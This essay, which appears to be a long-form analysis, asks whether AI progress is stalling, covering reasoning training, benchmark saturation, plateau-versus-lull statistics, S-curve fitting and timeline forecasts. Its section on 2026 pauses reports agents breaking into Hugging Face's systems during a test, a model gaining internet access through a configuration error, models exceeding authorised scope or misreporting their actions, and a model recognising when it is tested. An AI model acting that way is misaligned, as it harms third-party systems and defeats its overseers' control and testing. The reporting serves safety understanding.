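The main new source of improvement is reasoning training. Developers give a model problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or programming problems. The model writes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The model learns to break problems into steps, check its work and try another way when it gets stuck. This needs far less new human text than pre-training does, so a shortage of text is less of an obstacle. Developers can also let the finished model work longer on each question, which raised GPT-5.2's score on ARC-AGI-2.

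The timing roughly fits this explanation. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, five months after Epoch AI's trend becomes steeper. The gap may mean little, because estimates of when a trend changed are imprecise, or something else may have started the speed-up. ARC-AGI-1 gives clearer evidence, because years of larger models barely raised its scores and reasoning models then raised them sharply.

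*AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the AI100 panel's 12 main conclusions. The first is that scaling is running into limits of data and computation, which shifts the frontier towards reasoning. The last is that the pace of the past five years is unprecedented. Quoting only the first as proof of a stall misrepresents the panel.

Part of the dispute is also over what counts as scaling. Reasoning training uses a great deal of computation, so a company that uses ten times more for it is still scaling, though not in pre-training. Stanford HAI notes that reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years while training computation kept rising. The flat counts are weak evidence, since the leading companies no longer publish theirs. Pre-training also continues. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits the model to work on pre-training,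 reinforcement learning (the family of methods behind reasoning training) and alignment, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Outsiders therefore can't check whether pre-training yields less than it used to.

The strongest reason to expect a later slowdown is that reasoning training has diminishing returns of its own. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, it published charts in which accuracy rose by roughly equal steps each time computation grew by a constant factor. A tenfold increase in computation costs little at first compared with pre-training, but it becomes expensive once reasoning training takes up much of the budget. Some of the rapid progress since 2024 may have come from the early, inexpensive increases. If so, progress will slow unless developers find another method or keep raising their spending.

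Ramez Naam, a technology writer, estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the feedback from AI helping to build its successors would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be necessary just to avoid slowing down. He still expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology. Like Hooker and Sutskever, he doubts one route to faster progress but does not claim that progress has stopped.

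### Gains in use lag behind test scores

People who judge AI by its effect on work have better grounds for disappointment. Stanford HAI reports that 88% of surveyed organisations use AI and that 70% use generative AI in at least one business function. But the use of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, remained below 10% in nearly all business functions. Measured productivity gains are 14 to 26% in customer support and software development, but smaller or negative in work that needs more judgement.

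The AI100 panel concludes that "AI is not yet paying its way". According to Ana Maria Constantin, the panel found no sign of AI's economic impact in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns.

Reliability explains part of the gap. A model fails half the time on tasks at its 50% time horizon, and few employers would accept that. Suppose a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, where a task's length is the time a person would need to do it. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 5 hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of about 14 minutes. Real failures don't follow this rule exactly, but the calculation shows how a model can do well on day-long tasks in a test and still need supervision on much shorter ones at work.

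AI-written code can also pass automatic tests without being good enough for the people who maintain the software. Entrepreneur Middle East reports that METR asked maintainers to review AI-written fixes that had passed such tests, and they would have rejected about half. The same article gives 96% as the best current score on SWE-bench Verified. Because some of the benchmark's tests are faulty, the highest score should be roughly 84%, so some of the passing fixes may come from models trained on the original solutions.

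Medicine has a similar problem. Stanford HAI cites a review of more than 500 clinical AI studies, which found that nearly half used exam-style questions and only 5% used real clinical data. High scores on such questions are weak evidence of how a system would perform in a hospital.

Slow adoption and modest productivity gains do not show that the models have stopped improving. They describe how much people benefit from AI now, whereas a stall would mean that this benefit had stopped growing. Researchers have found growth where they have measured it. Stanford HAI estimates that the yearly value of generative AI to US consumers rose 54% in the year to early 2026, from $112 billion to $172 billion. Such estimates are rough, because most people pay little or nothing for the tools. Because adoption lags, a gain of 15 points on Epoch AI's index could still have much smaller effects in offices and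 hospitals than the chart suggests.

### Pauses and withheld models in 2026

In August and September 2026 some developers slowed down on purpose. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability. For two weeks afterwards, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning on models it was preparing for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, classed GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability, which OpenAI defines as the ability to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several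 weeks.

A second incident led to a wider pause. In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the previously unknown flaws the agents found, and cut off internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, after a pause of 11 days according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

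In late September OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what it had done. In a test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face incident, GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went beyond it in 48% of cases. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour, and gave no sign that it was less capable than GPT-6 Astra.

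These pauses were too short to have much visible effect. They lasted two weeks and 11 days, or 25 days in total, and the Capabilities Index rises by only about 1 point in that time at its rate of 14 points a year. Even if all progress at OpenAI had stopped, which it did not, the effect would be hard to see on a chart. But a pause of a year, or one that all the leading developers joined, would produce a flat stretch unrelated to the limits of the methods.

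OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after holding back its predecessor. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in an internal test using recently disclosed flaws, the new model took control of a browser or its JavaScript engine in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The flaws became public between June and August, so the newer model may have had more chance to learn about them in training. In a separate evaluation by the security firm Irregular, it also found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems, though it solved none of the 15 hardest challenges.

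Users see a different trend because OpenAI tightened the default restrictions so much that, by its own account, GPT-6.2 is less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. A benchmark that used only the public version could therefore show a decline in cyber capability while the underlying capability rose. Infobae also reports that the new Astra more often shows signs of recognising when someone is testing it, which makes any score harder to interpret. Testers need access to the model without its safeguards to tell a restriction from a loss of ability, and only the developers and a few outside groups have that access for the most capable models.

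## Telling a plateau from a lull: the cases compared

Each of the six cases contains a flat stretch, and six questions help to find its cause. Four are about whether progress really stopped: How close is the score to the ceiling? Do other tests still show gains? Is the error also flat on a logarithmic scale? Were people still putting in more work? The other two are about whether progress is likely to resume: Is a new method winning on small problems? Is there a known reason why the current methods must stop improving?

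The table takes one flat stretch from each case.

| | Telephone speech in 2010 | Switchboard after 2021 | ImageNet after 2022 | MNIST after 2013 | ARC-AGI-1, 2019 to 2024 | Language models in late 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the ceiling? | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, on the hardest tests |
| Gains on fresh or harder tests? | No comparable tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | No harder version yet | Yes |
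| Logarithmic error flat? | Falling until 2004, then no scores | Too few real errors left to tell | Yes | Yes | Nearly | No, by the Capabilities Index |
| Computation, data and effort growing? | Computation and data, but not testing | Mostly on other speech | Mostly on other images | Mostly on other text | Yes | Yes |
| New method winning on small problems? | Yes, on TIMIT | Yes, on other speech | Yes, on cut-out objects | Yes, on whole pages | Not clearly until 2024 | Yes, reasoning training |
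| Reason for current methods to stop? | Slow returns from data | Only faults in the test | Faults in the test, rising cost | Almost no errors left | Larger models barely helped | Shortage of text |
| Outcome | Lull | Saturation | Saturation | Saturation | Lull | Growth continued |

None of the six cases ended in a plateau, so always answering "not a plateau" would have been right every time. The cases can therefore show how to avoid false alarms, but not how well the questions would work for recognising a real plateau.

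The airspeed record, an example in Astral Codex Ten's May 2026 essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, may be a plateau from another field. Propeller aircraft and turbojets each improved until they reached their limits, and faster technologies replaced them. The record then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next technology. Since the stop was partly due to money, engineers may not have run out of methods.

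### How far is the score from the ceiling?

A score near its ceiling can hardly rise, even if the capability improves. On ImageNet, a system that answered perfectly would still be marked wrong about 8.6% of the time, so an error of 8.7% leaves almost no room for improvement.

We can't tell a plateau from a lull on a benchmark when nobody has measured the highest achievable score. In a February 2026 comparison that used the same supporting software for every model, the best model scored 23 points below perfect on SWE-bench Verified, but faulty tests probably accounted for about 16 of those points.

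A score far below a benchmark's maximum rules out saturation, but it doesn't distinguish a plateau from a lull. Models scored far below the maximum on ARC-AGI-1 during a lull, and they would also do so during a plateau.

### Does a fresh or harder test still show gains?

If a capability is still growing, scores should rise on tests that have room for improvement. For example, the leading page-reading systems were almost tied on OmniDocBench, while the best score on PureDocBench's real captures kept rising.

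Telephone speech in 2010 shows the question failing for lack of data, because NIST had not tested it since 2004.

New tests can also mislead because their first scores show how well models do now, but not whether they are improving. Low first scores are expected when test designers deliberately choose questions that current models fail. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a recent example, EBR-bench, in which models play the complex board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly. The first results, from July 2026, showed little evidence that the models learned from experience. This could be a real weakness that most other benchmarks miss, but results from several generations of models are needed to show whether the skill is improving.

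### Is the logarithmic error flat too?

This question identifies slowdowns that appear only because progress is measured by accuracy. It worked on ImageNet in 2017, when accuracy seemed to be levelling off but the error rate was still falling by roughly the same proportion each year.

It failed on the same benchmark after 2022, when the logarithmic error went flat mostly because of wrong labels. A flat logarithmic curve is therefore evidence against the methods only if the score is also well below a measured ceiling.

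Measures without a maximum have a related problem. METR plots time horizons on a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling takes up the same distance, but one doubling may be much harder to achieve than another. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a person needs makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced this assumption with a flexible curve f:

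log(P / (1 − P)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

Here P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, α is the system's ability, and β is the same for every system. If METR's assumption held, f would be a straight line. Instead, f is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so a half-hour task in this collection is not much harder for an AI system than a three-minute one.

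Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. About half of the doublings between GPT-4 and GPT-5 fell in the easier range. Even if ability grew at a steady pace, the horizon would rise quickly through this range and then more slowly.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their result makes the increases since GPT-5 more impressive, because those all came in the harder range. One weakness of the underlying data is that the human times for 29% of the tasks were estimated by an expert rather than measured in timed attempts.

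### Are computation, data and effort still growing?

A method is exhausted only if people keep working on it and make no progress. On PASCAL VOC, research groups competed every year and gained very little, which is good evidence that the detection methods of the time had stalled. There was no such evidence for telephone speech between 2005 and 2010, because the evaluation organisers had moved to other work.

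ARC-AGI-1 shows the limits of the question. By this measure it was the best candidate for a plateau among the six cases, yet reasoning models ended the run of flat scores. Most of the extra computation had gone into making the same kind of model bigger, so the flat scores showed that this method did not work on the puzzles but did not rule out others.

Effort can also stop for reasons unrelated to the methods, as when OpenAI suspended training in 2026 over security incidents. The dates of such pauses are usually public, so they are easy to compare with the period when a curve is flat.

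### Is a new method winning on small problems?

A lull in which the old methods have stalled ends when a better one arrives. New methods often succeed first on small problems, where experiments take fewer resources. Deep networks did well on TIMIT, a small speech benchmark, in 2009, two years before they cut errors in transcribing telephone calls by a third. The better method may also come from a neighbouring field. R-CNN, which ended the flat stretch in object detection, used a network from image classification.

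The same sign appeared in speech recognition around 1990, but it led to little for two decades because the small neural networks of the time improved results too little and engineers could not yet train bigger ones. So a win on a small problem is more convincing if the margin is large and the method can already run at a larger scale.

The sign can also be easy to overlook. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) point out in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that getting language models to reason in steps had been popular for some time before OpenAI's o1 models, the first that developers explicitly trained to do it. Few people could have known from the earlier results how much this training would add.

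### Is there a known reason why current methods must stop?

Good evidence for a plateau usually starts with a known limit. An epidemic must slow down when it runs out of people to infect, and anyone who knows the size of the population can say roughly when. Gaussian speech systems had a similar limit, because extra training speech reduced their errors so slowly. Engineers had good reason to expect little more from the method and abandoned it, but speech recognition as a whole kept improving.

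*Rest in Peas* takes such an argument too far by treating a weakness in the existing statistical models as a limit on learning from data in general. Fortner argued that sound does not carry enough information for reliable recognition, even with statistics from terabytes of example phrases, and that the approach of the previous two decades had therefore reached a dead end. The premise is reasonable, since people also use context to work out what they hear. But deep networks are statistical too, and they learned to use both sound and context much better than the older systems did.

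The shortage of text for pre-training has so far followed the same pattern. It limits one way of improving language models, and developers have turned to another. A limit on one method causes a plateau only if no other method can replace it, and nobody can list all the possible replacements in advance.

### The six questions applied to 2010

In May 2010, when Fortner published his essay, a careful reader could have answered all six questions from published work.

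Speech recognition had plenty of room to improve. Fortner's essay put the machines' error rate at ten times that of humans, and even the more accurate systems of 2004 were far behind people. Nobody had released new scores on telephone calls for more than five years, so there was no recent evidence of whether systems were improving. When scores were last available, BBN and LIMSI had been cutting their errors fast enough to halve them in less than three years.

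Computers were getting faster and the large Fisher collection was available, but the main sponsor and the main tester had turned to other tasks. Deep networks had just done well on TIMIT. Adding data helped Gaussian mixtures so little that there was good reason to think they were near the end of their usefulness.

The conclusion would have been that the flat stretch mainly reflected a lack of measurements, that the old method had little room to improve, and that a possible replacement existed but had only been tried on a small corpus. This slightly favours a lull over a plateau, but it doesn't indicate when progress would recover or by how much.

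Even this modest success is somewhat suspect, because anyone who writes such questions today knows what happened next and can easily pick out the TIMIT result as the one that mattered. A reader in 2010 would have had to find it among many other promising results on small problems, most of which are now forgotten.

### How long is too long without a new leader?

A flat stretch on the Epoch Capabilities Index would be stronger evidence of a plateau than one on a single benchmark, because the index combines more than 50 benchmarks. To judge how long the stretch must last before it suggests a plateau, one can look at how often a new model takes first place.

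Epoch AI tracked this from GPT-4's release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 on 29 February 2024 and was the first of 17 new leaders up to June 2026. That makes 17 changes in about 28 months, or 0.61 a month. If changes came at random at a constant rate r, the chance of seeing none in t months would be

P(no change) = e^(−r · t).

With r = 0.61, the chance of three quiet months in a row is about 16%, and the chance of six is about 3%. Three would therefore be unremarkable, but six would be fairly strong evidence that something had changed.

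These figures apply to a single period chosen in advance, but people who watch the index for years have many chances to notice a gap. Among 17 random waits, about three would exceed three months, and the chance that at least one would exceed six months is 36%. Two actual leads lasted more than three months, o1-mini's at 96 days and o1's at 98.

The formula also rests on assumptions that do not hold, including a constant rate of change. GPT-4 led for 352 days, and at 0.61 changes a month the probability of such a long lead would be about one in a thousand. Starting the count at GPT-4's release lowers the rate to 0.43 a month and raises the two chances to 27% and 8%. The index has therefore already been flat for almost a year, during GPT-4's lead, and it then rose faster than before.

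The formula also assumes that releases are independent, but companies watch one another and sometimes release models almost together. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, and both scored above the previous leader. Such clustering makes long gaps more likely than the formula predicts. Regular release schedules make them less likely, and this effect seems to have been stronger. Random waits with an average of 50 days would have a median of about 35 days, but the actual median was about seven weeks, nearly the same as the average. If that regularity continues, the chance of six months without a new leader is even lower than 3%.

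The count also gives every change equal weight, although the steps differ in size. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by only 0.5 points, while GPT-5.5 Pro beat GPT-5.4 Pro by 3.4. The smaller step is well within the margin of error, since Epoch AI's confidence interval for GPT-5 runs from about 147 to 156. Epoch AI acknowledges that several leads would have lasted longer if only statistically significant gains counted.

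Rivals also take longer to beat a large improvement than a small one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-mini and o1 led in turn from June 2024 to March 2025, each for nearly three months or more. Anyone counting changes of leader would have seen a slowdown just as reasoning models arrived. The top score is a better measure. At 14 points a year, it should rise by about 7 in six months, and no rise at all would be hard to attribute to measurement error.

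### What a flat stretch does to the odds

If the index goes six months without a new leader, Bayes' rule shows how much to revise the probability of each explanation. The rule multiplies each explanation's earlier probability by the chance of seeing the flat stretch if that explanation is true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

In this illustration, the starting probabilities are 80% for continued progress, 15% for a lull and 5% for a plateau. Under continued progress, a three-month period is flat 16% of the time and a six-month period 3% of the time. If a plateau or a long enough lull has already begun, both periods are certain to be flat.

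| Explanation | Beforehand | After three flat months | After six flat months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued progress | 80% | 39% | 9% |
| Lull | 15% | 46% | 68% |
| Plateau | 5% | 15% | 23% |

The flat stretch is strong evidence against continued progress, but it doesn't help distinguish a plateau from a lull, because both predict it equally well. After six months, a lull is still three times as likely as a plateau, as it was at the start. The probability of a plateau does rise from 5% to 23%, but only because continued progress has become less likely. Critics who see a flat curve and conclude that the methods are exhausted haven't compared a plateau with a lull.

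The curve will also almost certainly be flat if progress continues but the test is saturated and can't show it. When there is only a single benchmark, this explanation belongs in the table too, and it may be the most likely one.

A very long flat stretch is some evidence of a plateau, because lulls end. If lulls end at random after five years on average, the chance that one lasts at least t years is e^(−t/5). After five flat years this chance is 37%, and the odds in favour of a lull fall from 3 to 1 to about 1.1 to 1. After ten years a plateau is more than twice as likely as a lull. The five-year average is invented, and two lulls are far too few to estimate the real average.

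Other kinds of evidence can shift these odds much sooner. Suppose a new method already beats existing ones on small problems in 60% of lulls, but in only 20% of plateaus. Seeing such a method would raise the odds for a lull from 3 to 1 to 9 to 1. A well-established physical limit would lower those odds. These percentages are also made up, but they show why new methods and known limits matter more at this stage than another month of flat scores.

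### Why early S-curves mislead

Some forecasters try to find the end of a trend before it happens by fitting an S-shaped curve to the data. The most common choice is the logistic curve:

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate and t₀ is the midpoint, when y reaches half of L and growth starts to slow. Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the formula is almost the same as

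y ≈ L · e^(−k · t₀) · e^(kt).

This is an exponential curve. The ceiling L and the midpoint t₀ affect it only through the product L · e^(−k · t₀), so a ceiling twice as high with a slightly later midpoint gives the same early values. The next table compares an exponential curve with two logistic curves with the same initial growth rate.

| Doublings of the exponential | Exponential, no ceiling | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 100 |
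|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.7 | 13.8 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 72 |

After four doublings, the curve with a ceiling of 100 is only 14% below the exponential. METR's March 2026 correction alone changed some horizons by up to a fifth. The two curves are even harder to tell apart in real data, because the growth rate is also unknown. An exponential with a somewhat slower growth rate can follow a logistic curve until the logistic's midpoint, with a gap of no more than 2% of the ceiling's height.

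Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, show that even perfect measurements may not help. They write the growth of an S-curve as

growth = k · H(y) · y,

where H is a damping factor that starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling. In a logistic curve H falls steadily from the start. But if it stays at 1 until y reaches half the ceiling, growth up to that point is exactly exponential, and no amount of early data contains any trace of the ceiling. A new technology may spread this way if its early users behave quite differently from everyone else.

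When forecasters fit S-curves, the midpoint tends to fall near the present and the ceiling at about twice the current value. Sandberg and colleagues list many failed forecasts. Forecasters repeatedly predicted an imminent peak in world oil production while production kept rising. A July 2020 paper predicted that Covid-19 would infect 14.12 million people in total, but by the following year the count was at least ten times higher. Astral Codex Ten adds official forecasts that repeatedly showed the growth of solar power about to level off.

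*Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) reached the same conclusion about epidemics, using data on Covid-19 in Spain. A slowdown in new infections during the growth phase was not enough to predict when the peak would come, or even whether the measures in force would stop the spread.

Logistic fits become much more reliable once the data pass the curve's midpoint, but people most want a forecast before then. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* reports about 35,000 fits to simulated data. When the data covered at least half of the curve and each point was accurate to within 10%, the estimate of the ceiling was within 20% of the truth at a confidence level of 90%. *Trying to fit a logistic curve* found that a few points spread over the whole curve are better than many at one end.

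Knowing how the process works also helps. Sandberg and colleagues simulated a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, then took five noisy measurements before the midpoint. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when they had to estimate the growth rate too, and 1.04 when they knew it. Individual estimates were much less certain than these averages.

### An S-curve for AI

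The same difficulties arise in the dispute over METR's time horizons. METR fits an exponential curve, while Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models up to November 2025 and argued that a plateau was as plausible as continued exponential growth. The midpoint of their curve fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published, which is where Sandberg and colleagues would expect a fit to put it.

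Each side's curve fits well by its own measure of error. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% error counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, so a 10% error on GPT-5 counts more than 3,000 times as much as one on GPT-4. Their curve therefore mostly follows the last few models, which makes it sensitive to a recent bend but also to errors in those few points. They acknowledge that the two fits cannot be compared fairly and that data alone cannot rule out either curve.

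They also fitted a more complex model, in which the horizon depends on a base capability multiplied by the contribution of reasoning training, each following its own S-curve. The base capability reached its midpoint in November 2024, and reasoning was projected to reach its midpoint on 6 June 2026. Changing the form of the curve therefore moved the last turning point in the same data by exactly a year.

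The simple S-curve's predictions soon failed. Astral Codex Ten reproduces a chart in which the next model released is already far above the curve. GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes two months after the supposed midpoint. If the curve passed near that value, then by a rough calculation its ceiling could not be much more than twice as high, or about seven hours, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026.

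This does not refute the two-part model, whose forecast hardly differs from METR's until July 2026. The forecasts separate after that date, but METR's current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the best data for comparing them are no longer available. The Capabilities Index was still rising at its usual pace in September 2026. This is only weak evidence against the two-part model so far, because a logistic curve still grows at close to its fastest rate just after its midpoint.

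Astral Codex Ten suggests a default for people who do not trust any model of AI progress, known as Lindy's Law: expect a trend to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Under the version the essay uses, a trend that has lasted T years ends within the next s years with probability

s / (T + s).

Counted from 2019, the trend was seven years old in May 2026, so the chance that it would end within two more years was 2/9, or 22%. The result depends heavily on the starting date. Epoch AI estimates that the current faster pace began in April 2024. Counted from then, the trend was about two years old, and the chance was about half.

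## How forecasters judge whether transformative AI is near

Transformative AI is AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Because the term refers to this effect, a very capable system that nobody used would not count. This makes transformative AI awkward to forecast, since the effect would show up in economic statistics only years after the systems that caused it. Surveys and forecasting sites therefore use questions about abilities that might lead to such a change, some much narrower than others.

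In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research gives dates for two milestones, both based on the researcher Ajeya Cotra's idea of "parity". A field reaches parity when it would lose less by dismissing all its human workers than by going back to the AI of 2020. Greenblatt's median date for parity in AI research at the leading company is early 2031. His median for parity in everything needed to maintain and improve AI and to win wars, including mining, manufacturing and logistics, is late 2034. The second milestone is closer in meaning to transformative AI. Most surveys instead use artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed definition, so each survey supplies its own.

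### Surveys and forecasting sites

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest expert survey, in which AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers in 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the researchers were asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the 69-year gap means the wording strongly affects the answer.

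A period of little progress affects this kind of survey only if it changes respondents' minds. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the forecast date for AI to do all tasks moved from 2060 to 2047, probably because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had impressed people. Two disappointing years could make the date later again, but nobody can calculate by how much.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel, which makes changes of opinion easier to follow. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers answers from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters (people with strong records in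 forecasting contests). The experts' two answers together imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter and update predictions, are much earlier. On 26 July 2026 its forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. About 1,800 people had answered the first question and 1,900 the second. Both questions list specific tests. The second also requires a robot to assemble a model car, so progress in language models alone cannot meet its criteria.

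Metaculus forecasters can respond to a disappointing model the same day, so they register a flat stretch early but are also quick to overreact to it. People choose whether to take part, and those who expect AI soon may be more interested in the question. That could explain some of the gap between Metaculus and the institute's panel, although the different definitions must explain some of it too.

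### Extrapolating to a threshold

A third method picks a level of ability that should bring about a large change and asks when the current trend will reach it. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, works this way. Its main input is METR's time horizon. In the simplest version,

time to threshold = doubling time · log₂(threshold / current horizon).

If the threshold is 256 times the current horizon, it is eight doublings away. At four months per doubling, the trend reaches it in 32 months.

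A flat stretch can delay the forecast date in two ways. Suppose the horizon doubled six times in the past 24 months and then stays flat for six. Those six months are lost, and the average doubling time over the whole period rises from four months to five, so the remaining eight doublings would take 40 months instead of 32. A forecaster who fits the whole period would move the date back by 14 months, while one who treats the pause as a lull would move it back by six.

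The project moved its dates later at the end of 2025. It moved them part of the way back in April 2026, when Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. It moved them earlier again in late 2026, after a METR study of how Anthropic uses its own models.

The threshold is the weakest part of the method. AI has not yet taken over AI research, so nobody knows how long a horizon that would require. The current horizon is also uncertain, because METR's tasks are now too easy to measure the best models well.

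### AI that speeds up its own research

The fourth method directly models the feedback between AI progress and AI research. If better AI speeds up the research that improves AI, progress could accelerate even if companies stopped adding staff and computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this a self-sustaining acceleration and works out how strong the feedback would need to be for it to happen.

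Their condition has three factors:

r · e · c > 1

Here r is the return to research, meaning how fast algorithms improve compared with how fast research effort grows. The second factor, e, is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third, c, is how much the index rises when algorithms become more efficient, meaning that the same training needs less computation.

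Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which makes r equal to 1. From past models, Cunningham and colleagues estimate c at about 6.5, so e has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. If efficiency doubles, the index rises by 6.5 · ln 2, or about 4.5 points. In the past, research effort had to double each time efficiency did to keep progress steady. If 4.5 points of better AI can double research effort by themselves, progress can continue without more people or chips.

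Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, after the index had risen by 16 points since early 2025. This gives an estimate for e of about 9% per point, compounded, so a rise of 4.5 points would increase research effort by less than half. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gain, but also that the feedback has been growing stronger.

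Naam uses the same model to estimate that the feedback is 5 to 10 times too weak. With the engineers' fourfold gain, the formula gives a factor of only 1.8. The results differ mainly because they assume different gains in researchers' productivity. Naam's range corresponds to researchers being only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive as before. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would put the factor at about 3.5 to 7.

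The threshold is no more certain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year, not threefold. This would raise r to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, below their estimate of 9%. But research effort has probably grown faster too, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. With these inputs, the model can't show which side of the threshold AI is on.

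A flat stretch would change this forecast by lowering r. If algorithmic efficiency grew only 1.5-fold a year while research effort kept tripling, r would fall to 0.37 and the threshold would rise to about 42%. A stall in algorithmic progress would therefore count heavily against an acceleration, but a flat benchmark score would matter only if it reflected such a stall.

Even when feedback is above the threshold, capability can grow faster than exponentially without reaching infinity in a finite time, according to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). A true explosion would require the time needed to build each new generation of AI to shrink rapidly towards zero, which is hard to imagine while training runs take weeks or months.

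The METR study of Anthropic is the best outside evidence so far that the feedback has become important. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, reports its main finding in *Iron Makes Iron* (2026): by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

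Outsiders can't check most of this because the study uses Anthropic's internal version of the capability index, and Anthropic removed much of the data from the public report. Epoch AI's public index had shown no further speed-up by September. Critics quoted by Ball also point out that Anthropic's spending on computation was growing faster than its models' capabilities. Smith cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each step of progress has cost more than the one before and that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

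Even so, some forecasters moved their dates a long way. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gives a somewhat under 50% chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027, which he presents as lower than the AI Futures Project's new estimate. He also complains that people should have revised their views months earlier, since the companies had been describing the same trend all along.

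| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Machines able to take over every occupation | 50% by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Median 2050 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
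| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Greenblatt | March 2026 | Parity in AI research | Median early 2031 |
| Greenblatt | March 2026 | Parity in AI's supply chain and in war | Median late 2034 |
| Mowshowitz | Late 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Under 50% in 2027 |

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is among the more confident forecasters. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), he gives a chance of more than 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. Greenblatt gives 26% for almost the same event by the same deadline. Both men follow the research closely and see much of the same evidence.

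### Greenblatt's revision after GPT-5

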